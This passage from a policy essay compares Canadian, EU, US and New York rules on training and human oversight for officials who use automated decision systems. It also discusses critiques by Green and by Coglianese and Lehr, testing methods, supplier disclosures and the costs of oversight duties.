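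Departments must review and update the assessment on a schedule they choose and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The guide suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV, for systems that affect many people and for conditions that change quickly. This part of the Canadian regime comes closest to requiring that an agency keep understanding its system, since someone has to re-examine the system and answer questions about it. But the questions concern the system and its safeguards, and a team of specialists could answer them all without speaking to the officials who use the system.

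### Outside review, enforcement and the 2025 amendments

In Canadian peer review, outside experts examine a system before its launch, and the department publishes their report or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers check the impact assessment answers, data quality, model design and risk management plans. The guide also recommends that they receive the training material and instructions meant for staff and consider the department's approach to training. They can therefore criticise a bad course, but they cannot observe whether it worked because they report before most officials have used the system on real cases.

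The reviewers' report must record which version of the model they examined, because that version may not stay in use for long. According to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope, only a significant change obliges the department to complete a new impact assessment and see whether new requirements apply.

The 2023 text sets no fixed penalty for a department that neglects any of this. The Treasury Board may impose whatever measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, and a general compliance framework lists possible consequences for institutions and individuals. One part of government therefore decides whether to discipline another. By the autumn of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted to "increase and verify departmental compliance", according to its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The overview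 recommended that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance. The department would submit this report before launch, so it too would show little about what staff understood two years later.

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as more transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and consistency with other policies. It does not mention training. Legal writing has been slow to take up the new version. For example, *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) still relies on the 2023 text for the rule that a human must make the final decision at the higher levels.

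The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) is a proposal that preceded the amendments. It should not be mistaken for the law, because its section numbers do not match those cited in the official guides to the amended directive. It would have required training suited to their role for all employees who develop, use, manage or make decisions about a system, even at Level I. At Levels III and IV, the training would have recurred and covered the technical side, so that staff had "an up-to-date understanding" of how the system works. No earlier Canadian wording states this aim so directly. However, the proposal dropped the existing Level IV requirement to verify that people had completed their training, and did not add a test of what they had learned.

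Another proposed rule might have produced better evidence. It would have required departments to record client complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a human overrode the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. If an office overrode 40 results in a year and later checks confirmed that 35 of the overrides were right, its officials would evidently know something about where the system fails. If an office overrode nothing while clients won 35 appeals, it would have a problem that its attendance list would not show.

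### Visa officers who may not know the rules

Canada's immigration department uses a machine-learning system to sort applications for visitor visas made from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's impact assessment and the published peer review with what applicants write about the process online. The system sorts applications by complexity and can determine on its own that a straightforward applicant is eligible. An officer still checks whether each eligible applicant is admissible, for example on security grounds, and only officers can refuse an application. The impact assessment rated the system Level II.

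The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. The reviewers from the National Research Council praised its transparency but recommended trying more complex methods, including neural networks. The department kept the tree because the alternatives would have been harder to explain, a choice that supporters of explainable systems would want.

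But according to the assessment, officers do not know the rules that the system uses to sort and approve applications, and they receive no information about its analysis of a case. Das and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep the algorithm from influencing officers' judgment. The reasoning is respectable, because an officer who never sees a score cannot defer to it. The department therefore avoids one form of automation bias by withholding information from officers, whereas most advocates of oversight would try to train officers to resist that bias.

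The drawback is that officers cannot watch for the system's characteristic mistakes. They may reopen a finding of eligibility if they come across information that affects it, but they have not been told what the finding was based on. Suppose the tree approves people mainly because they have visited Canada before and left on time. An officer who knew this would know to look for signs that an applicant's circumstances had changed since the last visit. Officers are also not completely insulated from the system's findings, since an officer who is asked to assess someone's eligibility can presumably infer that the system did not approve it.

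Whether this arrangement keeps officials understanding the system depends on which officials have to understand it. The modelling team evidently can, since the department reports audit trails, a change log and a record of overrides, and the peer review endorsed retraining the model every three months. The officers who decide cases cannot, but the rules allow this because Level II requires only documentation. A department could reasonably have specialists understand the system and officers understand the case, but then the specialists have to learn from the officers' decisions, because no one else can notice a bad approval. Das and colleagues found that the peer review mainly evaluated the modelling and not how officers made decisions. Many of the internal records that might settle the question are not public.

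Because the system is retrained every quarter, the interval between courses would also matter if officers were trained on the rules. An officer who took a course in January would face a new version in April, another in July and a third in October. An annual course could teach how the system works in general, but officers would need a short notice with each version to learn the details, and the 2023 text does not require one.

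Applicants know even less than officers. In the online discussions, people who had received refusal letters compared cases to work out how much money in the bank is enough. One said an officer had refused a friend with C$1,500 permission for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds. The posters chose to write about their problems and do not represent applicants generally. Their posts are also weak evidence against the software, because officers made the refusals and presumably wrote the reasons. The discussions do show that applicants can lack a usable explanation even when the system is well documented and a person makes the decision. Providing that explanation is a separate duty from ensuring that officials understand the system.

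### What the Canadian register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). About 86% of the systems were for government employees, so the competence of those employees matters to most of the systems on the register.

The fields the study describes cover a system's name, purpose, users, capabilities, data sources, developer, results and use of personal information. None is for training or human review. Departments could mention these in free-text descriptions, but Das and colleagues found they rarely did. One entry concerns a border agency tool that searches 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The entry gives almost no indication of how officers interpret the flags, so an outsider cannot tell whether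 a flag is a hint, a reason for a mandatory search or something in between.

Departments may be training their officials even though the register doesn't show it. The government describes the register as an early version assembled from existing documents, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and plans to replace it after consultation. Anyone copying an old description into the register would have had no reason to add a training plan. But neither parliament nor the public can use the register to find out whether departments comply with the training rule. Adding two or three fields would fix much of this.

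The evidence on impact assessments is more troubling. Das and colleagues saw few completed assessments in the register, and they cite a separate count by Western University's Starling Centre in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available one. The other tools did not necessarily break the rules, since many government tools translate documents or search case law and make no decision about anyone, and the directive exempts systems from before April 2020. But the assessment sets a system's impact level, which determines the training required. If a department wrongly skips the assessment, its staff may never learn that they should have been trained.

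The register also omits Chinook, at least under that name. Visa officers use this spreadsheet-based tool to view condensed application files. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. The directive applies to any technology that assists an official's judgment, whether or not it counts as AI, so a tool's absence from an AI register does not determine what its users need to understand.

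### The European Union's duties on suppliers and agencies

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and for examining visa and asylum applications. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a system like Robodebt would fall outside these duties in the EU, although Canada's directive would cover it.

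Article 14 governs design. The supplier must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As DLA Piper summarises the article, the people assigned to oversight should be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output, and disregard or override it;
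- interrupt the system where necessary.

This list is close to a definition of understanding the system, and it is more precise than Canada's requirement of documentation or courses. A supplier cannot ensure that officials gain this understanding, though. It can describe known weaknesses in the instructions and provide a stop button, but it cannot control whether an overworked official reads the instructions or dares to press the button.

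Article 26 therefore requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an official may see that an output is wrong and still need a manager's permission to reject it. Because the article requires competence as well as training, an agency could not safely defend itself with a training certificate if its overseer did not know the system's basic limits. That makes the rule stronger than Canada's, at least on paper. The article sets no method for measuring competence and no schedule for renewing training. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to consider new training when a supplier updates the system, retrains the model or adds data, but the Act does not require it.

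Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, govern the system internally and handle complaints, and they must update it if they find it is out of date. They must also report the results to the supervising authority. This gives an outsider a document to examine, but the document describes the planned oversight, not how well the overseers perform.

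Article 4 imposes a weaker duty that applies to AI of every risk level. It requires organisations to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", taking account of their background and how they will use the system. A caseworker could become literate in this sense by learning that language models produce made-up facts and that people tend to trust them too much, but she would still need to learn that her own tool tends to drop dates from long interviews.

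The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the oversight duties on high-risk systems like these, with a deadline of August 2030 for systems already intended for use by public authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the 2026 date, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed removing the literacy duty on organisations and instead having governments and the Commission encourage literacy. The proposal, which the French Sénat published, describes these changes as part of a programme to reduce the regulatory burden on citizens, businesses and administrations while keeping the highest standards of protection. An agency therefore cannot rely on the 2024 text alone to determine its current obligations.

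The proposed delay would matter a lot for this view because it would postpone the specific duties. Data protection law would still apply in the meantime. It restricts decisions that software makes alone, and European regulators insist that a person whose involvement is supposed to take a decision out of that category must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. But these rules only concern whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an official is involved in every case, the rules do not oblige the agency to track how the system's behaviour changes.

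A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. In a country that exempts them, a supplier could face a large fine for poorly designed oversight features, while a benefits agency that gave its officials no time to use those features would face none.

### The United States' minimum practices

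American federal agencies follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies spend and operate. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services.

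One of the practices, "human training and assessment", requires agencies to give the people who operate a high-impact system enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be periodic and specific to the product, so a general course on AI would not be enough. The word "assessment" goes further than the Canadian text because it suggests that somebody should check what operators can do. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, method or interval. An agency could plausibly comply by testing its caseworkers on twenty realistic files containing five known errors, or by giving them a multiple-choice quiz at the end of a video.

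Other practices support the operators. Agencies must test a system before use and complete an impact assessment. They must then monitor it for declining performance and harmful effects, including those caused by changes in the system, its data or the setting in which they use it. They must also provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for people to appeal. This monitoring could have alerted the invented agency that its retrained model had added 350 people to the fraud list. The memorandum does not explicitly require the agency to tell its caseworkers. A diligent agency would include the finding in its next round of training, but an agency with separate offices for monitoring and training might not.

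Under this definition, an agency could argue that a score used only to select claimants for investigation is not a principal basis for stopping anyone's benefit. OMB makes this argument harder by listing uses that it presumes to be high-impact and requiring an agency that disagrees to document why. Canada's directive has a wider scope and would leave less room for the argument.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for existing systems. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, which is a heavier formal consequence than any in the Canadian text. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track these waivers and report them to OMB. Small, time-limited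 pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

Waivers make sense for some practices in an emergency. A waiver for training would be harder to justify, because an agency too busy to teach its operators how to read an output is also likely to be too busy to notice when the output is wrong. The more basic weakness is that the agency's own officer decides whether a waiver is necessary, and no court or independent regulator has to agree. An affected person may not know that the official who handled the case had no training on the tool.

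A new administration can also easily change the practices, because they rest on a memorandum rather than a statute. M-25-21 itself replaced a March 2024 memorandum that had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Agencies that had spent a year sorting their systems into those categories then had to decide which systems were high-impact.

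## The view that testing and public review matter more than officials' understanding

The Canadian, European and American rules all rest on the assumption that a trained official with enough authority will catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that this assumption is mostly false and that laws which rely on it do harm. He would instead require an agency's leaders to show that a system works before using it, and then to win public approval. The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are far more optimistic about machine learning, but they also put testing first. They think US law requires agencies to validate their models but not to explain how the models work inside.

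### Green's argument

Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that software makes alone, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that an official must keep the discretion to depart from the software's output. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring conditions: the official can overrule the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information.

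Green first argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can escape a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". In criminal justice and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes little. Green argues that the stronger requirements fail because, in most studies, people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, even with explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control in theory, but one that becomes rubber-stamping when the caseload is heavy.

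Green doubts that training can fully solve this. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is good when the official and the algorithm see the same data, but weaker when the official has information the algorithm lacks, such as a letter explaining why a form was late.

The second claim is that a law requiring ineffective oversight makes a bad system look safe. Green says an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if officials often need to override it because it is inaccurate, or if it ignores something the decision depends on. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS reoffending score when sentencing. Judges had to keep their discretion and receive a written list of concerns about the score.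 The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to do so, whatever discretion the judge has.

Oversight rules also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen the system. The case is also evidence against the view that understanding is enough, because the chief knew the error rate and defended the technology anyway.

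Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output, so most of the criticism concerns the duty of human review. Green's own proposal needs analysts who can do a different job, comparing error rates across thousands of cases.

### Green's two stages

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. Some uses cross a "red line" and are out of the question, and Green puts police face recognition among them. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect its source code, training data and development. The two answers together suggest who should decide:

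| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public, which can reveal common mistakes and help developers test remedies. The agency would then run experiments with the officials who will use the system. Green found no existing policy that required such tests before launch, and Canada's peer reviewers report before most officials have used the system. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if the evidence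 suggests that officials can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. If the agency adopts it, it must keep collecting data, for instance on whether officials override the output more often for one racial group than another.

The second stage is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for regulations, in which they publish a draft, take comments and justify the final text in light of those comments. *Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on private suppliers of government AI, similarly favors direct participation and community control over expert oversight.

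The British asylum summaries show how demanding this would be. Deciding whether someone needs protection takes much judgment, so officials would work without the tool by default. To justify using it, the Home Office could show that summaries improve decisions by having officials assess the same claims with and without them, including some faulty summaries. Its pilot counted faulty summaries and asked users how confident they were, but neither measure shows whether decisions improved. Evidence that the tool saves time probably wouldn't be enough either.

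Green does not say which later changes to a system would need new approval, since both stages come before adoption. Canada's visa model is retrained every three months. Requiring a public hearing for each new version would make hearings almost continuous. Without any further hearings, the department would soon be using a model the public had not approved.

### What US law requires an agency to explain

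In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish two kinds of openness. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what the government has and does, including its source code. "Reasoned transparency" means the government gives reasons for its actions. Machine learning creates a special problem only for reasoned transparency, because even someone with all the code may be unable to explain in plain words how a model reached its result. They argue that the law doesn't require the government to give such an explanation.

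They consider the hardest case, in which an algorithm alone determines a decision about a person. To satisfy due process, they think, the agency would have to disclose:

- the outcome that the algorithm predicts and the goal it optimises;
- the data it used about the person, so that the person can correct mistakes;
- how often the algorithm is right on test cases;
- the results of checks that the software ran as intended.

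Federal courts also strike down agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Coglianese and Lehr expect an agency to pass this test, in most cases, if its system serves a lawful purpose, produces validated results and is used as intended. They compare it to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises someone for storing food too warm generally has to show only that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly.

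The main precedent cited for this view is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). A federal agency had listed a population of beluga whales as endangered, using a statistical model that predicted a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it chose that model from 31 possible ones. The judge did not ask why the model performed well, but sided with the agency because independent scientists had reviewed the model, it fitted the observed decline, and Alaska had proposed nothing better.

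Neither comparison fully applies to a fraud score. Scientists had specified the whale model themselves and could presumably have explained it, so the court was deferring to people who understood their tool. A thermometer can be checked against another thermometer at any time, but a benefits agency normally learns the truth only about the claimants it investigates. Fraud models, unlike thermometers, may also be retrained.

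An agency can still lose a legal challenge because of secrecy. Teachers in Houston sued over a scoring system that their school district used as a basis for dismissals, because the supplier would not reveal its formula even to the district. In 2017 a federal court allowed their due process claim to go to a jury. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court rejected a complaint about secrecy because the company had published its list of variables and the defendant could check his own answers. Coglianese and Lehr treat secrecy as a problem of contracts more than of machine learning. An agency can negotiate the right to disclose what it needs to, or a judge can inspect confidential material in private.

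Coglianese and Lehr describe a legal minimum, and they say good government may call for more. The minimum may be lower than their list suggests because, as they note, courts usually accept an agency's decision not to validate a model. If testing is to replace officials' understanding, legislators will have to require it explicitly.

### What would take the place of officials' understanding

Outcome testing means comparing a system's results with the truth. The invented benefits agency knows that its retrained model flagged 800 of 10,000 claimants and that 215 of them had committed fraud. It doesn't know how many of the other 9,200 had. To estimate this, it could investigate 300 of them at random. If six had committed fraud (2%), the model would be missing about 184 cases, nearly as many as it catches, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be anywhere from 70 to 400.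 Even a very well-trained caseworker could not discover this by studying flagged files.

An independent auditor can run the same tests and has no stake in the result, but needs to know that the model being tested is the one that decides real cases. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to check this for agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. The model would run in a protected area of a processor, which would sign a record of the model, scoring guide and input behind each result. An auditor could then detect a substituted version without seeing the model. Such a record would help with systems like the asylum tools, whose supplier might change the model without outsiders knowing. Bicakci stresses that the record cannot establish whether a score was fair or correct.

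Software can also check the explanations that agencies send to people. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They used a language model to translate the programme's regulations into logical rules and the reasons in an agency's notice into the same form. A solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then compared the two. If they conflict, the solver identifies the provisions involved.

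In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. This exceeded the $2,082 limit in the worked example, so the solver found the notice consistent with the law. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

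The test used 50 appeal cases, each with its real outcome and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer every time in four of the five areas of law, and 90% of the time in the fifth, student status. It was worse at identifying the relevant provisions, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each test case depended on a single rule, and a reversed outcome is an easy error to catch. Real notices are more likely to contain subtler mistakes, such as an overlooked exception.

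A method like this could have caught some of the errors in Colorado's benefits software, if the notices had stated the asset limit that no statute authorised. But it checks only the stated reason, not whether the decision was right or whether the system acted on that reason. An agency could use an opaque score to select people and then send each of them a letter giving a legally valid reason. The method also depends on someone who knows benefits law. The hearing record in the worked example contains two income limits for a single person, $1,354 normally and $2,082 for households in a special category. The man in the example was over both, but for someone with an income of $1,700 the answer would depend on which limit applied.

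### Someone has to choose the tests

All these methods require somebody to decide what to measure. An agency might test its fraud model for errors by age, sex and nationality and never find out that it is unreliable for seasonal workers, because nobody thought of them as a group. Even an accuracy figure depends on what counts as fraud in the data. Whoever chooses the tests has to know the system and the people it affects well enough to see what needs checking.

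Defenders of testing can reply that this needs only a few specialists, who may work outside the agency, and that public review brings in people who know what the specialists have missed. Seasonal workers' representatives might well raise the problem at a hearing. This is a fair reply, but it only shifts the duty to understand the system to other people. Coglianese and Lehr themselves acknowledge that agencies need adequate staff and resources to use machine learning well.

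Tests also miss problems that nobody foresaw. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the model used 15 data points, and an employee then checked the applications it selected. Guo and Geiger (2025) covered its failure in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which presents the reporting project, says the city revised the model after tests revealed bias. A pilot on live applications then showed some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system.

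The pilot was itself a test, and it stopped a flawed system before full use, which is roughly what Green wants. The case can also be read as a failure of testing, since the earlier tests had not been enough. The pilot's success depended on the city measuring the right things and being willing to give up a project in which it had invested heavily. A pilot also ends, so it cannot reveal problems that arise years after launch.

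### What suppliers tell agencies

Agencies buy most of their AI systems, so they often depend on the supplier's own account of how a product was built and tested. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information these accounts contain. The study analysed 39 forms that suppliers had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, and included interviews with 19 people from suppliers and public bodies. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use.

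Suppliers described the purpose of their products fairly well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms included no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other suppliers gave figures such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, which an agency can't judge without knowing what was in the test.

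Interviewees gave several reasons for this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so suppliers treat them as advertising. Suppliers also fear that competitors will get technical details through public records requests. Some suppliers could not have answered anyway, because they build on another company's model and don't know what went into it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the forms to start a conversation and get their evidence from audits, pilots and their own testing.

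The forms were voluntary and mostly written for the public, so a contract could obtain more information. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) argue that trade secrets are not the biggest obstacle, because outsiders rarely need the protected code. In their view, agencies must properly record what an algorithm is for and how they validated it, and contractors must tell the agency enough about how they developed it. An agency still needs staff who can recognise an uninformative answer. One public employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem. Someone with that attitude might easily accept "90% accuracy" as proof that the AI had solved it.

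### Evidence of oversight as a test of understanding

Green's demand for evidence can support a duty to test officials' understanding. If the benefits agency wants officials to review each fraud flag, Green would require it to show that they can do this well. The obvious way is to give them files with known right answers, including some where the model is wrong, and count how often they accept the good flags and reject the bad ones. An official who can pick out the bad flags on seasonal workers has shown that they can find errors, which is part of continuing understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account on which effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. On that account, even a conscientious official should do badly on the test if they know nothing useful about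 the system.

The results would also go out of date. Officials who did well with the model that flagged 500 people may do badly with the 350 names that the new version added. Green wants monitoring after launch partly because how officials use an algorithm can change over time. Repeating the test after every significant update would be a modest extension of this monitoring, although Green does not propose it.

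Agencies could not rely on published research for the evidence. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Each agency would have to test its own staff on the kinds of cases they handle, which costs money and takes officials away from their work.

Green's test measures how well people and software decide together, and officials might pass it without understanding much about the software. For example, the agency could require them to record their own view of a file before they see the score, a technique Green considers promising. They might then make better decisions while knowing nothing about the model. A legislator who cares only about correct decisions could accept that, but one who also wants officials to explain the system or spot a new kind of fault would have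 to test for those abilities separately.

If officials failed the test, someone who believes in trained oversight would send them on another course, whereas Green would not let the agency use the system with them as its safeguard. Green's rule would give the agency a strong incentive to set an easy test, so someone outside the agency should probably choose the test cases.

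## The view that such duties cost more than they give

Other critics doubt that the checks do enough good to justify the time they take. Officials who are reviewing outputs, attending training or completing assessments have less time to process claims, so claimants wait longer. These critics also compare software with the process it would replace, in which clerks lose files and apply the same rule inconsistently. If an agency postpones a better system to finish its paperwork, claimants have to rely on the worse one for longer.

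Suppose that clerks wrongly refuse 8% of an agency's 10,000 claims a year, and that a new system would wrongly refuse 5%. If the agency spends six months on an assessment before launch, about 150 more people are wrongly refused. But if the new system would have wrongly refused 12%, the same delay prevents 200 wrongful refusals. An agency that hasn't tested the system can't know which case it is in, so the example supports quick testing more than no testing.

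### How much there is to gain

Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024), in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, tried to measure how much of the British central government's work software could take over. The study, led from the Alan Turing Institute, found 377 services that together handle about 965 million transactions a year. One service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million of them. Only 201 of the services require an official decision, and these handle about 143 million transactions a year.

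For each of the 201 services, the researchers read the public webpage and instructions, worked out what the government would have to do, and matched that work to an international list of 193 work tasks. They called a service highly automatable if at least three quarters of its tasks were routine, such as filing documents or verifying information. By this measure, 84% of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million, are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each of these would free about 2 million hours, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work.

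The researchers assumed a saving of one minute to show the scale. The resulting 1,200 years of work is about a quarter of one percent of what a civil service of about 500,000 people does in a year, though a saving of ten minutes would free ten times as much. The researchers worked without the help of the departments concerned and did not measure how much was already automated, so the government may already have made some of these savings. But they also left out local government, the health service and the upkeep of existing claims, where there could be further savings.

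The gains are also unevenly spread. All the services of the two driving agencies passed the threshold, while benefits and childcare were among the least automatable topics. Much of the easy saving therefore seems to come from work such as vehicle licensing, where a duty scaled to the stakes, like Canada's, would probably require little. The researchers separately examined 20 of the less routine services and rated 14 as having medium potential for generative AI, including applications for benefits and visas. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so those ratings may now be too low.

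The Department for Work and Pensions expects its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator. A rule that delayed such a system for a year could be expensive, but one that made the department notice a bad update could save money by keeping investigators from spending their time on honest claimants.

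### What the duties would cost

Estimates of the costs are vaguer. The ICO expects fewer harms and smaller legal bills to outweigh the time organisations spend reading and applying its new guidance. But its assessment excludes the effects of the law itself, so it doesn't show what human review costs a benefits office.

How much staff time is needed depends heavily on which duty the law imposes. Human review takes more time as the number of cases rises. If officials had to spend 20 minutes on one in every 20 of the 120 million British transactions, review would use up all the time saved, which is one minute per transaction. The time needed to keep officials' understanding current depends more on how many officials there are and how often the system changes. Two days of training a year for 5,000 officials would take 10,000 working days, or about 43 years of work, a small part of the 1,200 years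 saved. The objection that such duties take too much time is therefore much stronger against reviewing every case than against training and testing the people who run the system.

Documentation is hardest for small government bodies. A village that buys one tool to sort housing complaints may need much the same assessment as a state tax department but has fewer people to write it. In a larger agency, the few analysts who can write a good assessment may be the ones who would otherwise be looking for errors.

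Critics can also point to surveys in which organisations blame regulation for slow adoption of AI. The ICO cites one in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a barrier, and another in which 37% of business leaders had no plans to use AI at work, largely because the rules were unclear. Both surveys covered businesses, not government agencies. The second also largely reflects uncertainty about the rules, which a clear duty might reduce even if it were strict.

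### New York's review rule

In 2024 New York passed a law that would have put a strict duty into practice. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, covered fixed-rule software as well as machine learning. State agencies could buy or use such a system to deliver public assistance, or for anything with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare, only if it was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review".

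The Act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by one or more people who "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality of, and are trained to use" the system. They also needed "the authority to intervene or alter the decision under review", including the power to approve, deny or modify it.

This comes closer to a duty of continuing understanding than most other countries' rules, because it made understanding the system a condition of using it. But the Act did not specify how an agency should establish that its reviewers understood the system, or how often they needed retraining.

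The definition also left open whether someone had to review every decision, which greatly affects how much staff time it requires. For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, spending six minutes reviewing each one would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time staff. Reviewing a 1% sample would take 100 hours. The phrase "control of the process" suggests that a sample might be enough, while "the decision under review" suggests a person looking at a particular file.

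The Act also required an impact assessment before an agency used a system, and at least every two years afterwards. Each assessment had to evaluate whether the system achieved its objectives, summarise its algorithms and training data, and report tests for accuracy, bias, security and foreseeable misuse. One of the people responsible for the human review had to sign it, which would have given a named official a reason to read it. The agency had to send the assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using the system. It also had to publish the assessment, with redactions where disclosure would cause specified kinds of harm.

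Two of these provisions could have been burdensome. The Act required a new assessment before any material change that might alter the system's outcomes. If retraining counted as such a change, an agency that retrained its model every quarter, as Canada's immigration department does, would have needed four assessments a year. The Act also required agencies to stop using a system if an assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes". It did not specify how large a disparity had to be, or allow for the possibility that the clerks who took over would be more biased than the software. It also had no waiver like the one in the American federal memorandum M-25-21.

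No agency ever had to follow the review rule or carry out the assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 21 December 2024, with its main provisions due to start a year later. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended* reported that on 14 February 2025 she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 822* (2025), that deleted both.

The legislature then passed the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 8295-D* (2025), which brought back the definition and the assessments every two years and extended them to local government, including villages and fire districts. It left out the ban on using a system without review. Its section on assessments refers to tools "permitted under" the preceding section with meaningful human review, but that section only requires agencies to publish a list of their tools. A court might have read this wording as requiring review or treated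 it as a drafting mistake.

Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025, and the restored rules were due to start a year later. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026) repealed them before they took effect. It became law on 13 February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831*.

| Date of the law | Human review | Assessments every two years | Job protections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
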